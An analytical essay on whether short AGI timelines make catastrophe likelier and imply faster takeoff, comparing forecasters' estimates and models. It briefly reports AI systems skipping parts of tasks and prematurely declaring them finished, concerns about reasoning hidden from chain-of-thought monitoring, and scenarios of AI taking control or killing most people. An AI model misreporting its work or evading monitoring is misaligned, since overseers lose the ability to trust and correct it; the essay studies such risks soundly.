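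Suppose you have no view on either question, and a forecaster tells you that AGI will arrive soon and that alignment is hard. You think it equally likely that she is an expert who is right 90% of the time and that she is guessing. You should then be 70% confident that alignment is hard. If AGI does arrive soon, the chance that she is an expert rises from 50% to 64%, and your confidence that alignment is hard should rise to 76%. This works only if skill at predicting when AGI will arrive carries over to judging how hard alignment is. A good record of predicting benchmark scores shows that someone can extrapolate trends, but it may tell you very little about their judgement on how to control a superhuman system.

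The same trust can lead people to count one judgement several times. Suppose three friends tell you that alignment is hard, and each opinion, taken alone, deserves a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their opinions separately, you should multiply your odds by 2 three times, which takes you from 40% to 84%. If all three got the opinion from the same essay, you should multiply only once, which takes you to 57%. Published papers can overlap in a similar way. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This is a different problem from the ten failures, so it adds evidence. But Wen and Kirchner worked on both projects, and both came out of Anthropic. If a shared habit of experimental design makes the agents look better than they are, it could do so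 in both papers.

Double counting can also happen across beliefs. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, partly because she expects AGI soon. A reader who adopts her 50% and then raises it because AGI is coming soon has counted the timeline twice. A reader who takes his views on timelines, alignment and policy from her might also treat their consistency as confirmation, but they are consistent because one person thought of them all. Agreement with an expert is a good reason to trust her on other questions only if the reader reached his own view without her help.

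### Name the observation

We can test whether shared evidence justifies a pair of beliefs by first naming the observation narrowly enough that someone on the other side would agree it happened. We then estimate how likely it would be if the first belief were true and if it were false, and do the same for the second belief without using the first answer. If the observation would be just as likely whether a belief is true or false, it should not change that belief, however alarming the observation is.

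OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, a more efficient architecture that reuses parts of the network and can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This alarmed several safety experts. Fortune (2026) reported that their main fear was that other companies would copy the design and go further, not that it had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. So OpenAI's use of looped Transformers is weak evidence about how well aligned Astra is, and somewhat stronger evidence about what competing companies are likely to do. Someone who treated it only as bad news about Astra could easily have become more confident in the wrong belief.

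Sometimes one experience contains several observations. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes AI systems doing what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results are easy to check. The post's estimate of the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a bit below 30%, mostly because of results like these and because several new models in a row had beaten expectations. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for everything learned in the period, including evidence against short timelines, such as how slowly the systems' judgement was improving. The same systems also skipped parts of their tasks and declared themselves finished too early, which the post counts as everyday misalignment. This second observation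 is the one that bears on whether alignment is hard, so it needs its own likelihood ratio. That ratio may be modest, because the post suggests that some of the systems' apparent stupidity comes from poor incentives in training, which developers may be able to fix.

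## Do short timelines make catastrophe more or less likely?

Anyone who agrees with the Redwood post that AI is now more likely to automate its own research by the end of 2028 should also raise their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2035. A disaster that needs very advanced AI can't happen before such AI exists. Whether AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early is a separate question, though people often give a single p(doom) for both.

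### Catastrophe by a date, and catastrophe given AGI

If only AGI can cause the catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(AGI by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050 if AGI arrives by then)

Suppose two people agree that the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 is 20% if AGI arrives by then and zero if it doesn't. One gives a 95% chance to AGI by 2050 and the other 50%, so their estimates of a catastrophe by 2050 are 19% and 10%. This 9-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about when AGI will arrive, and it equals the 45-point difference between their AGI forecasts multiplied by the conditional difference of 20 points (0.45 × 20 = 9).

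The more dangerous people think AGI is, the more their timelines affect a forecast with a deadline. If two people put the risk from AGI at 80%, but one gives a 95% chance of AGI by the deadline and the other 50%, their estimates of a catastrophe by then are 76% and 40%. The gap shrinks as the deadline moves later. If both give 95% to AGI by 2150, their estimates of a catastrophe by then are the same. A deadline can also exclude disasters that take a while to unfold. In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 (discussed in AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and kills almost everyone in 2030.

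The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and put the chance of a catastrophe by then at 2%. Dividing 2% by 40% gives a risk of about 5% if AGI arrives by 2050. This is only approximate, because the medians may come from different experts, and AI weaker than AGI could also kill a tenth of humanity. But an expert with these credences who became certain of AGI by 2050, and changed their mind about nothing else, would raise their estimate of the risk only from 2% to about 5%.

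### The preparation argument

People who think early AGI would be more dangerous usually argue that the world will have done less to prepare for it. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, that nobody yet knows how to specify the values of such systems, and that there may be only a few years left to learn how.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes the argument by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 case, most governments and industries have hardly adopted AI, the American government has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, people have had almost another decade of progress in science, mathematics and cybersecurity,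 some of it with AI's help, and governments and philanthropists have had longer to notice the danger. The safety field has also had time to grow. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

According to the note, takeoff would probably also be slower if AGI comes later. Even if takeoff speed didn't depend on timelines, the extra years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but only if people use them. A movement can lose its funding or its sense of purpose, and many forecasts of late AGI include a period in which progress stalls and investors lose interest.

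The main reason to doubt that longer timelines are safer, according to the note, is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train current models on human text, so the models understand much about human values before anyone tries to shape their behaviour. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games would be harder to teach. AGI will probably come from current methods if it arrives soon, but may not if it arrives in 2045. Forethought still thinks it "quite likely" that the risk is lower on longer timelines, but doesn't estimate by how much.

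### How much of the work has to happen in sequence?

The preparation argument is stronger if some research takes a long time however many people work on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrated this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 years each, and adding researchers can't speed up a chunk. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish these chunks, even if it also gets all 900 years of parallel work done.

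Soares gives studying the behaviour of existing systems as an example of parallel work, because many people can make observations at once. His examples of serial work are theoretical, such as Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks a field often has to train a generation on slightly wrong concepts before someone young and skilled enough finds better ones. If alignment needs three such generations, five years of intense work at the end won't be enough.

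A bigger field can't solve this problem. Suppose 100 people start on the parallel work, their number grows by 20% a year, and each newcomer begins a five-year piece on arrival. They finish all 900 person-years of parallel work within nine years, then wait another 16 years for the four chunks.

The result depends heavily on the share of the work that is serial, which Soares chose for illustration. The table varies only that share. It keeps his total of 1,000 person-years and his four equal chunks, and it assumes there are enough people for the parallel work.

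| Serial share | Length of each chunk | Finished if AGI is 10 years away? | Finished if AGI is 30 years away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 12.5 years | No | Yes |
| 10% (Soares) | 25 years | No | Yes |
| 20% | 50 years | No | No |

Whether AGI is 10 or 30 years away matters only in the middle two rows. Someone who thinks all four rows equally likely should give a 25% chance of finishing in 10 years and a 75% chance of finishing in 30, a difference of 50 points. Someone who gives 40% to each of the outer rows and 10% to each of the middle ones should give 40% and 60%, a difference of 20 points. So a person who is nearly sure that alignment is easy, or nearly sure that it is hopeless, has little reason to care about the date. The length of the longest serial chunk, rather than the total serial share, sets the minimum time. If the 100 serial person-years fell into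 twenty chunks of five years done in parallel, the whole project could finish in five years.

AI systems that do research could shorten that chunk. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a research agenda can be worth starting even if humans won't have time to finish it, because they can hand it to AI systems once those are good enough. Soares was answering people who expected many more researchers to join near the end, but one researcher who thinks ten times as fast is different from ten researchers. If humans had finished eight years of a 25-year chunk, an AI working ten times as fast could do the other 17 in about 20 months. Its developers would need to be able to trust the work, though, and to have those 20 months before AI became dangerous. The short, benchmarked tasks that Chen and colleagues gave their agents are weak evidence about research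 of this kind.

### Why an early arrival might be safer

Some people think short timelines make catastrophe less likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. Two outsiders who tried to state the strongest case for this view granted that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. The case therefore depends on other things that tend to come with short timelines.

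One argument that short timelines make catastrophe less likely is that fewer developers would be involved. When Altman wrote, only a handful of companies could train the most advanced models. They were all Western, and most of them at least acknowledged the danger. With more time, barriers to entry may fall, staff may leave to found rivals, and the newcomers may be less careful. *Are short timelines actually bad?* adds that China might have been a bigger player if the language model boom had come ten years later, and that global coordination is much harder than coordination within one country. The post leans towards the view that founding OpenAI did more good than harm, but also against speeding up AI in 2023. These views are consistent, because an earlier start can help even if going faster after that would hurt.

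Forethought gives rough numbers for the Chinese part of this argument. One of its two estimators gave China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 30% if in 2035 and 50% if in 2045. These figures don't show that sooner is safer overall, because both estimators thought a group of fewer than 20 people was least likely to end up controlling nearly all the world's resources if automation came in 2035. They put the chance at 20% and 13.5% for 2035, and between 20% and 25% for 2027 and 2045. By this measure, late automation is worse because of the risk of Chinese dominance, and early automation is worse because of the risk of a coup in the United States. These estimates cover risks from people who use AI, not the risk of AI escaping human control.

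Another argument is that researchers learn more from a year with strong AI systems than from a year without them. They can test safety methods on something close to AGI, regulators have a concrete problem to respond to, and the public gets practice living with the technology. Earlier work may also study the wrong kind of system. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that ten years before large language models came to dominate the field, nobody working on alignment was planning for them.

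If this is right, giving up time now for time later can make sense. Suppose faster development removes 12 months from the period before strong systems exist and adds four months to the period with them, so that AGI arrives eight months sooner. The trade reduces risk if a month with strong systems is worth more than three without. Soares would presumably reject that ratio, since his four chunks need calendar years and strong systems don't shorten them. People who favour the trade also have to explain how moving faster now adds those four months. Altman's explanation was compute overhang. If developers use up the available computing power early, less of it is left to cause a sudden jump.

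### Do timelines matter for alignment research?

People who say that "timelines don't matter" for alignment may mean a narrower claim about research strategy. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued that the date of AGI should rarely change what alignment researchers work on. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas. Decisions about training new people have a horizon of about five years. Beyond that, whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away makes little difference to anyone's plans.

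Wentworth allowed that the difference between 10 and 100 years "may matter a lot for our chances of survival", so his post gives no reason to think timelines and catastrophe are unrelated. A person can consistently believe that early AGI is far more dangerous and that the same research is the best response whether AGI comes early or late.

His critics thought even the narrower claim went too far. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble today's models, and that methods for looking inside those models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth replied that researchers should then ask which design will come first rather than when AGI will arrive, since the design influences the date. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, thought the date could also give information about the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would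 come much later, and people would have time to find designs very different from today's.

Wentworth and Soares also disagree about how much an unfinished project helps. In Soares's model, 24 years of work on a 25-year project contribute nothing. When a commenter objected that some research, such as defining what an agent is, helps only after many years, Wentworth answered that the most important progress comes from solving problems that block many approaches, so every step helps with something. If he is right, each extra year before AI arrives lowers the risk a little, with no sudden drop when a long project is finished.

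### What forecasters said in 2022

In September 2022, Lifland asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of several periods. He thought nobody had surveyed this before. His own estimates fell by five percentage points with each later period, from 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030 to 45% if it arrived after 2060.

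Lifland explained them by dividing his overall 50% chance of success into three parts. In the first, worth 10 points, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and when advanced AI arrives hardly matters. In the second, worth 20, researchers solve alignment through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs. More time probably helps here, partly because the field can grow, though a later arrival might leave researchers less time with strong systems. In the third, also worth 20, governments and companies slow development to give researchers time. Lifland was unsure whether a later arrival would help with that, because it might bring more warning shots, but the leading developers might by then be people who don't care about alignment at all. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

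Other people gave very different answers. The table shows the answers of six of them, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much less worried than most.

| Forecaster | AGI in 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
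| Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Korzekwa | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Thirty-seven people estimated the risk both for AGI arriving in 2025–2030 and for AGI arriving after 2060. All but two gave the earlier period the higher risk, and the median difference was 38 points, so Lifland's 15-point difference was small for the group. The other two each put the risk 27 points higher for the later period. Respondents chose to take part in an online poll and answered quickly, and Kokotajlo voted twice by accident, so the median reflects the views of one worried community and is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

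Kokotajlo said that his risk figures for the later periods were higher than he had expected. He had previously said that humanity would probably be fine if the people who expected AGI much later were right. But when he imagined AGI arriving in 2042, some of the scenarios were strange, such as a frightening accident in 2025, a successful ban for 15 years, and then North Korea building AGI on much cheaper hardware. A late date may mean that AGI was hard to build, which he found reassuring, or that an obstacle such as a ban delayed it and then failed. He was confident that the risk was very high if AGI came soon, but very unsure about the risk if it came late.

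Lifland also published his timeline, which gave AGI a 37% chance of arriving by 2040, so we can calculate how much the timeline affects his risk estimates. Suppose somebody shared his conditional risks but gave 60% to AGI in 2025–2030, 30% to 2030–2040 and 10% to 2040–2060. That person's overall risk would be 57.5%, against Lifland's 50%. However, their risk of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2040 would be 52.5%, against his 21%. If the two compared only their by-2040 figures, they would think they disagreed deeply about how dangerous AI is, even though they agree on the risk for each arrival period.

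### What they say now

Lifland's timeline has since shortened. In his 2022 figures, the median date for AGI was around 2050, and in the AXRP interview he recalled that it was about 2031 when the AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. With the conditional risks he gave in 2022, that change should have raised his overall risk to about 56%. Online lists of such estimates now put him at 35–40%. The lists don't give a date or define the event precisely, so the fall may not be real. If it is, he now thinks AGI is less dangerous than he did in 2022, by more than enough to offset the effect of his shorter timeline.

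In the interview he said he was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". He had tried a very simple model in which the odds depend on how much computing power a company uses for alignment, compared with what a full-speed race would use, and on how well its leaders make decisions. The model doesn't include the date, although the date could matter if it affects either factor.

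The scenario also emphasizes the final months. In the ending where humanity survives, the leading company uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this happens to work. Lifland said the team tried to write an ending in which the company had more time to be sure, but couldn't find a geopolitically realistic version. On this view, an extra ten years before AGI would help mainly by giving the company better methods or a longer lead for those months.

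Kokotajlo has also changed his timeline without giving up his main worry. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he now expected AI to take longer to become able to code autonomously. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said he saw the delay as a narrow window for action, with the alignment problem unsolved whether AGI comes in the late 2020s or after the mid-2030s. In July he told an interviewer that AI had a 70% chance of going horribly wrong. Hamamoto, in a company column about the interview, points out that the figure is for AI taking control, though many readers took it to be for human extinction. The 70% is lower than both the 90% and the 75% Kokotajlo gave in 2022 for AGI before 2040, though the two questions were worded differently.

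He also thinks deliberate delay is very valuable. In a long interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he discusses "AI 2040: Plan A", his team's proposal for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development. Governments that agree to slow down already take the danger seriously, so this kind of delay should reduce the risk more than an equally long delay that happened only because AI was difficult to build.

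Short timelines have become a poor guide to who is worried about existential risk. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* observes that a decade ago people argued about whether AGI was 20 or more than 100 years away, while today even people relatively sceptical about existential risk often expect AGI within five or ten years.

### The sign and size of the link

Nearly everyone who has published figures thinks AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early, but their estimates of how much more vary widely. Kokotajlo's 2022 answers imply that the risk is 40 percentage points higher if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 than if it arrives after 2060. The difference is 15 points for Lifland, eight for Grace and two for Pope. A low estimate can't fall by many points, but it can still fall by a large proportion. Grace's falls by two-thirds between the two periods, while Lifland's falls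 by a quarter.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to think short timelines make catastrophe more likely, since they put the risk at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. Part of that difference comes from the 2100 deadline, because slow progress makes AGI less likely to arrive by then. For the deadline to explain the whole difference, the experts would have to give AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 after slow progress, and they gave it 80% overall. If their figure for the slow case were 70%, the risk given AGI would be about 3%, which would still leave a gap of about seven percentage points. Some of that gap may come from takeoff speed, because the rapid scenario describes fast progress as well as an early date.

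Most people who argue that an early arrival is safer give no numbers. Altman gave none, and the only forecasts in Lifland's thread that support the claim come from the two exceptions. Forethought's estimators think war and engineered pandemics become slightly more likely if AI research is automated later, because the world is exposed to them for more years. Their estimates rise from 3% for 2027 to 5% for 2045 in one case, and from 1.5% to 4.5% in the other. These increases are too small to cancel even Lifland's 15 points, and they concern catastrophes other than an AI takeover.

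If two people agree on the risk for each arrival date, but one gives 90% to AGI by 2030 and the other 10%, and both put the rest after 2060, their overall risk estimates should differ by 12 percentage points using Lifland's figures and 32 using Kokotajlo's. People often disagree by more than that about how dangerous AGI itself would be. Lifland's risk for the latest arrival is 45%, nearly four times Grace's for the earliest.

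## Do short timelines imply a fast takeoff?

In his 2022 reply to Heninger, Kokotajlo judged that short timelines and fast takeoffs go together on balance, but he gave no numbers for the two opposing effects he weighed. Forecasters, including Kokotajlo, have since built models that include both effects. In these models, whether short timelines imply a fast takeoff depends on how takeoff's start and end are defined, and on why AGI arrives when it does.

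### Takeoff from where to where?

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a model he built for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In the model, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, and ends when AI could do all of them. "Readily" means a firm could automate the task at a profit with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson put a 50% chance on takeoff lasting less than three years.

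When Davidson counted only the tasks in AI research, the chance fell to 30%. He expected AI to automate its own field first, so a takeoff measured from 20% of AI research tasks starts earlier, when AI isn't yet giving much help. Actual use in the economy would be slower still. Davidson guessed that aligned AI would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because regulators, workers and cautious managers would delay it.

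In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on AI 2027, gives separate estimates for several endpoints. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The table compares his estimates with Davidson's and with those Lifland published in December 2025.

| Forecaster | Takeoff starts when AI | Takeoff ends when AI | Median length |
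|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | could do 20% of all cognitive work | could do all of it | 3 years |
| Davidson | could do 20% of AI research | could do all of it | 3 to 10 years |
| Lifland | can replace a leading company's programmers | far outdoes the best humans at nearly all cognitive work | 1 to 3 years |
| Alexander | can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years |
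| Alexander | can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | could fit a century of technological progress into a year | 10 years |
| Alexander | can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | actually does half of them | 10 years |

Alexander could therefore say that he expects a four-year takeoff or a ten-year one without contradicting himself.

The endpoint also affects whether timelines are evidence about takeoff. Alexander's main reason to expect a short gap between AGI and superhuman AI is that AI may speed up its own development, which is also why he thinks AGI might come early. His reasons to expect a long gap include shortages of computing power and limits of current methods, which would delay AGI too. Early AGI should therefore make a short gap to superhuman AI more likely. But his main reason to expect offices to adopt AGI slowly is regulation, which has little to do with when AGI arrives.

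In a Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, fields such as batteries and robotics will make per calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software while the physical world hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. On the slow view, AI progress can't accelerate much until AI has automated the physical industries it depends on, so physical technology speeds up before AI can do all of science. Cotra thinks that if takeoff is slow, AI will probably automate science later.

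She also points out that people with the shortest timelines often mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Suppose two people agree on every step of AI progress up to superintelligence in 2040. One uses "AGI" for a system they both expect in 2028, and the other for one they both expect in 2036. The first person would report a 12-year takeoff and the second a four-year takeoff. In a survey of people like these, short timelines would go with slow takeoffs, even though the respondents disagree only about what "AGI" means.

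### Easy to build, so early and fast

If AGI is easy to build, it should come early, and the step up to it from slightly weaker AI should be small. Davidson's model expresses this in terms of effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of cognitive work. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, after the floating-point operations in which people count computing. The length of takeoff depends on the gap and on how quickly effective compute grows:

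length in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 5.7 years to close at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

The total computing that AGI needs limits how large the gap can be. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to about 10³¹ raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from 50% to 70%, and of one shorter than a year from 25% to 40%. A late AGI could also mean slower growth during takeoff, because companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever and chip designers may be nearing physical limits. But an early date is only indirect evidence that AGI needs little computing, so learning the date alone should probably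 change the three-year probability by less than 20 points.

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, also links short timelines to fast takeoffs. In the model, AI first reaches the point where it can replace a leading company's programmers. It then improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all of the company's AI research. After that, progress depends on whether AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

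In the model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. If the first took six months, five doublings would take 17 months. With Lifland's median settings in the newer model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if better research taste were the only source of speedup, so five doublings from the same start would take 45 months. More chips and better coding would shorten both times.

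With Lifland's settings, doublings sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 17% of all simulated runs and in 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. (A superhuman coder can do the work a company would get from 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast.) By Bayes' rule, runs that accelerated this sharply were also about twice as likely as the average run to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Still, about two-thirds of the early runs accelerated less sharply than AI 2027.

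The model's builders gave two reasons for the difference. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so runs with high values for these get there early and keep accelerating. The builders also built in a correlation between how quickly AI's coding improves and how quickly its research taste improves. That correlation is plausible, but because it is an assumption, whatever it adds to the difference between 17% and 35% is not independent evidence that the link exists. The two percentages don't show how much it adds.

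When a reader experimenting with the online version slowed AI's progress at coding, the time between full coding automation and superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four, though the reader hadn't changed any setting meant to control takeoff. One of the builders then delayed coding automation until about the start of 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. He thought takeoff was longer mainly because the company's computing power would be growing more slowly by then, though the shape of the automation curve might also contribute.

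### When AGI is only a few years away

Short timelines entail a fast takeoff only if takeoff ends at AGI and hasn't started yet. If AGI is a year away, for example, such a takeoff must last less than a year. In 2023, Davidson thought AI probably couldn't readily do even 1% of the world's cognitive tasks. If it can now do 20%, takeoff as he defines it has already begun, and the time left until AGI no longer limits its total length. The date of AGI also doesn't limit the time from AGI to superintelligence.

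Christiano's definition of takeoff leads to nearly the same connection. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a forum post that explains his argument, defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo argues that, on Christiano's view, AGI in 2030 would mean that the world economy doubles between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, much faster than the economy has grown so far.

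If a gradual takeoff and AGI by 2030 are hard to reconcile, people can give up either one. Kokotajlo wrote that this tension mostly made Cotra and Christiano doubt that AGI would come within ten years, while it mostly made him doubt that takeoff would be gradual. They agreed about the link but started with different levels of confidence in the two beliefs. The link alone therefore doesn't justify expecting a fast takeoff. A person with strong independent evidence for a gradual takeoff should lengthen their timeline instead.

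### Why a slow takeoff can bring AGI forward

Christiano wrote in 2018 that the main disagreement about takeoff concerns what happens before superintelligence, so a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In a discussion transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come further from the present. Both points can be true. If the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a slow takeoff brings useful AI sooner, but people who expect a slow takeoff often think AGI is harder to build and so expect the whole process to take longer.

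The effect at a given difficulty can be worked out in a simple model. Let W be the research still needed for AGI, measured in years of work without extra help from AI. Let G be the part of it that remains when takeoff begins, and suppose that AI makes research s times as fast from then on. Then:

length of takeoff = G ÷ s

years until AGI = W − G + (length of takeoff) = W − (s − 1) × (length of takeoff)

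With W fixed, each extra year of takeoff brings AGI s − 1 years sooner. Davidson found that AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. If s = 2.5, a takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years, which is the same trade-off Davidson found by experimenting with his full model. The match may be partly coincidence, since AI's help grows during takeoff in his model but stays constant in this one.

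The table applies the formula to four cases, with s = 2.5 and all figures in years.

| Research needed (W) | Research left when takeoff begins (G) | Length of takeoff | Time until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 1 | 28.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 3 | 25.5 |

Someone who thinks all four cases are equally likely learns nothing about takeoff from AGI arriving within ten years, because half of the early cases and half of the late ones have a one-year takeoff. But if they think an easy AGI has the small G 80% of the time and a hard AGI has the large G 80% of the time, the chance of a one-year takeoff is 80% if AGI arrives within ten years and 20% if it arrives later. In this model, short timelines correlate with fast takeoffs only if each extra year of takeoff comes, on average, with more than s − 1 extra years of research, which is 1.5 years here.

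*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, calls it counter-intuitive that a smaller FLOP gap delays AGI and advises Davidson to point this out wherever it comes up. The reviewer also thought Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. Some of Davidson's evidence was about how much extra training it takes to go from weak to strong play at a single task such as Go, but the relevant gap is between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI. A larger gap would make takeoff slower and, if AGI is no harder to build, bring it sooner. Yet the reviewer saw a good chance that some new training or prompting trick would make takeoff both much faster and much sooner than the model predicted. These two opinions are consistent because such a trick would make AGI easier to build.

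Readers of *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* objected that holding the difficulty of AGI fixed isn't enough to establish its claim. One pointed out that the answer depends on which date the two scenarios share before counting early AI's help. If both would reach AGI in the same year without that help, the extra help in the gradual scenario makes AGI arrive sooner there. But if both would reach AI half as advanced as AGI in the same year, AGI can still arrive later in the gradual scenario, and in the reader's example it came 25% later even with early AI's help. Another reader noted that early AI attracts money and talent, but more investment won't bring AGI any sooner if the field already has all it can use.

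### Two meanings of compute overhang

Altman's 2023 case for short timelines relied on the claim that an earlier AGI would have a slower takeoff, partly because of "less of a compute overhang". Two outsiders who reconstructed his case said computing power could jump later through a breakthrough in chips, a sudden increase in investment, or the end of a moratorium on large training runs. They also argued that developers can coordinate more easily while training takes so much computing power that it is obvious who is doing it, and that coordinated developers could move through takeoff more slowly.

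One reader thought the argument about overhang was backwards, because companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on computing power and so could scale up AGI at once if it came soon. The reader took "overhang" to mean computing power that developers could buy or divert but haven't yet put to use. Suppose the company that builds AGI is using 2% of the world's suitable chips. Getting the rest would give it 50 times as much computing power. If AGI arrives ten years later, when the leading company already uses 25%, it could gain at most a factor of four. In this sense of overhang, an earlier AGI can take off faster.

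Altman's claim makes more sense if the overhang is the computing power that builds up before anyone finds the algorithm AGI needs, because a later AGI would then take off faster. Suppose AGI needs one missing idea and the world's stock of computing power grows by half each year. After ten years the stock is 58 times as large, so an idea that would have let a company run 10,000 copies of AGI at the start would let it run 580,000.

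The wait matters only if AGI's computing needs don't also rise. If AGI arrives ten years later because it takes 58 times as much computing power to run, the extra chips only make up for that, and the company can still run 10,000 copies. Altman's argument therefore holds only if something keeps AI's use of chips from growing as fast as the supply, such as a missing idea or a halt to training. The reader who found the argument backwards noted that many people in the field thought algorithms were unlikely to improve in sudden jumps. If they are right, companies will use most of the new chips as they arrive, and less overhang will build up.

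A later debate about Altman's plans to expand chip production drew attention to the difference between when AGI arrives and what happens before then. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then resumed work, AGI would arrive 20 years later, but takeoff would be no faster. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AGI might arrive the next day, after a one-day takeoff. Hastening or delaying AGI therefore has no fixed effect on takeoff speed.

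Altman's plans, reported to involve as much as $7 trillion, would add to the computing power available to the first AGI. Critics therefore thought the plans conflicted with his argument about overhang. A defender replied that if developers use new chips as soon as factories make them, AI will improve steadily and people can find its faults along the way. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* lends some support to the critics. In its simple model, short timelines can coincide with softer takeoffs, but shortening timelines by investing more probably makes takeoff faster.

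### Why is AGI late?

Kokotajlo had doubts about the AI Futures Model's link between short timelines and fast takeoffs. When his group released the model, he wrote that part of him expected an extremely fast takeoff if AGI came late. He reasoned that vast amounts of computing power would have built up by then, and that the first methods to work would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick gains. He also trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact parameter values.

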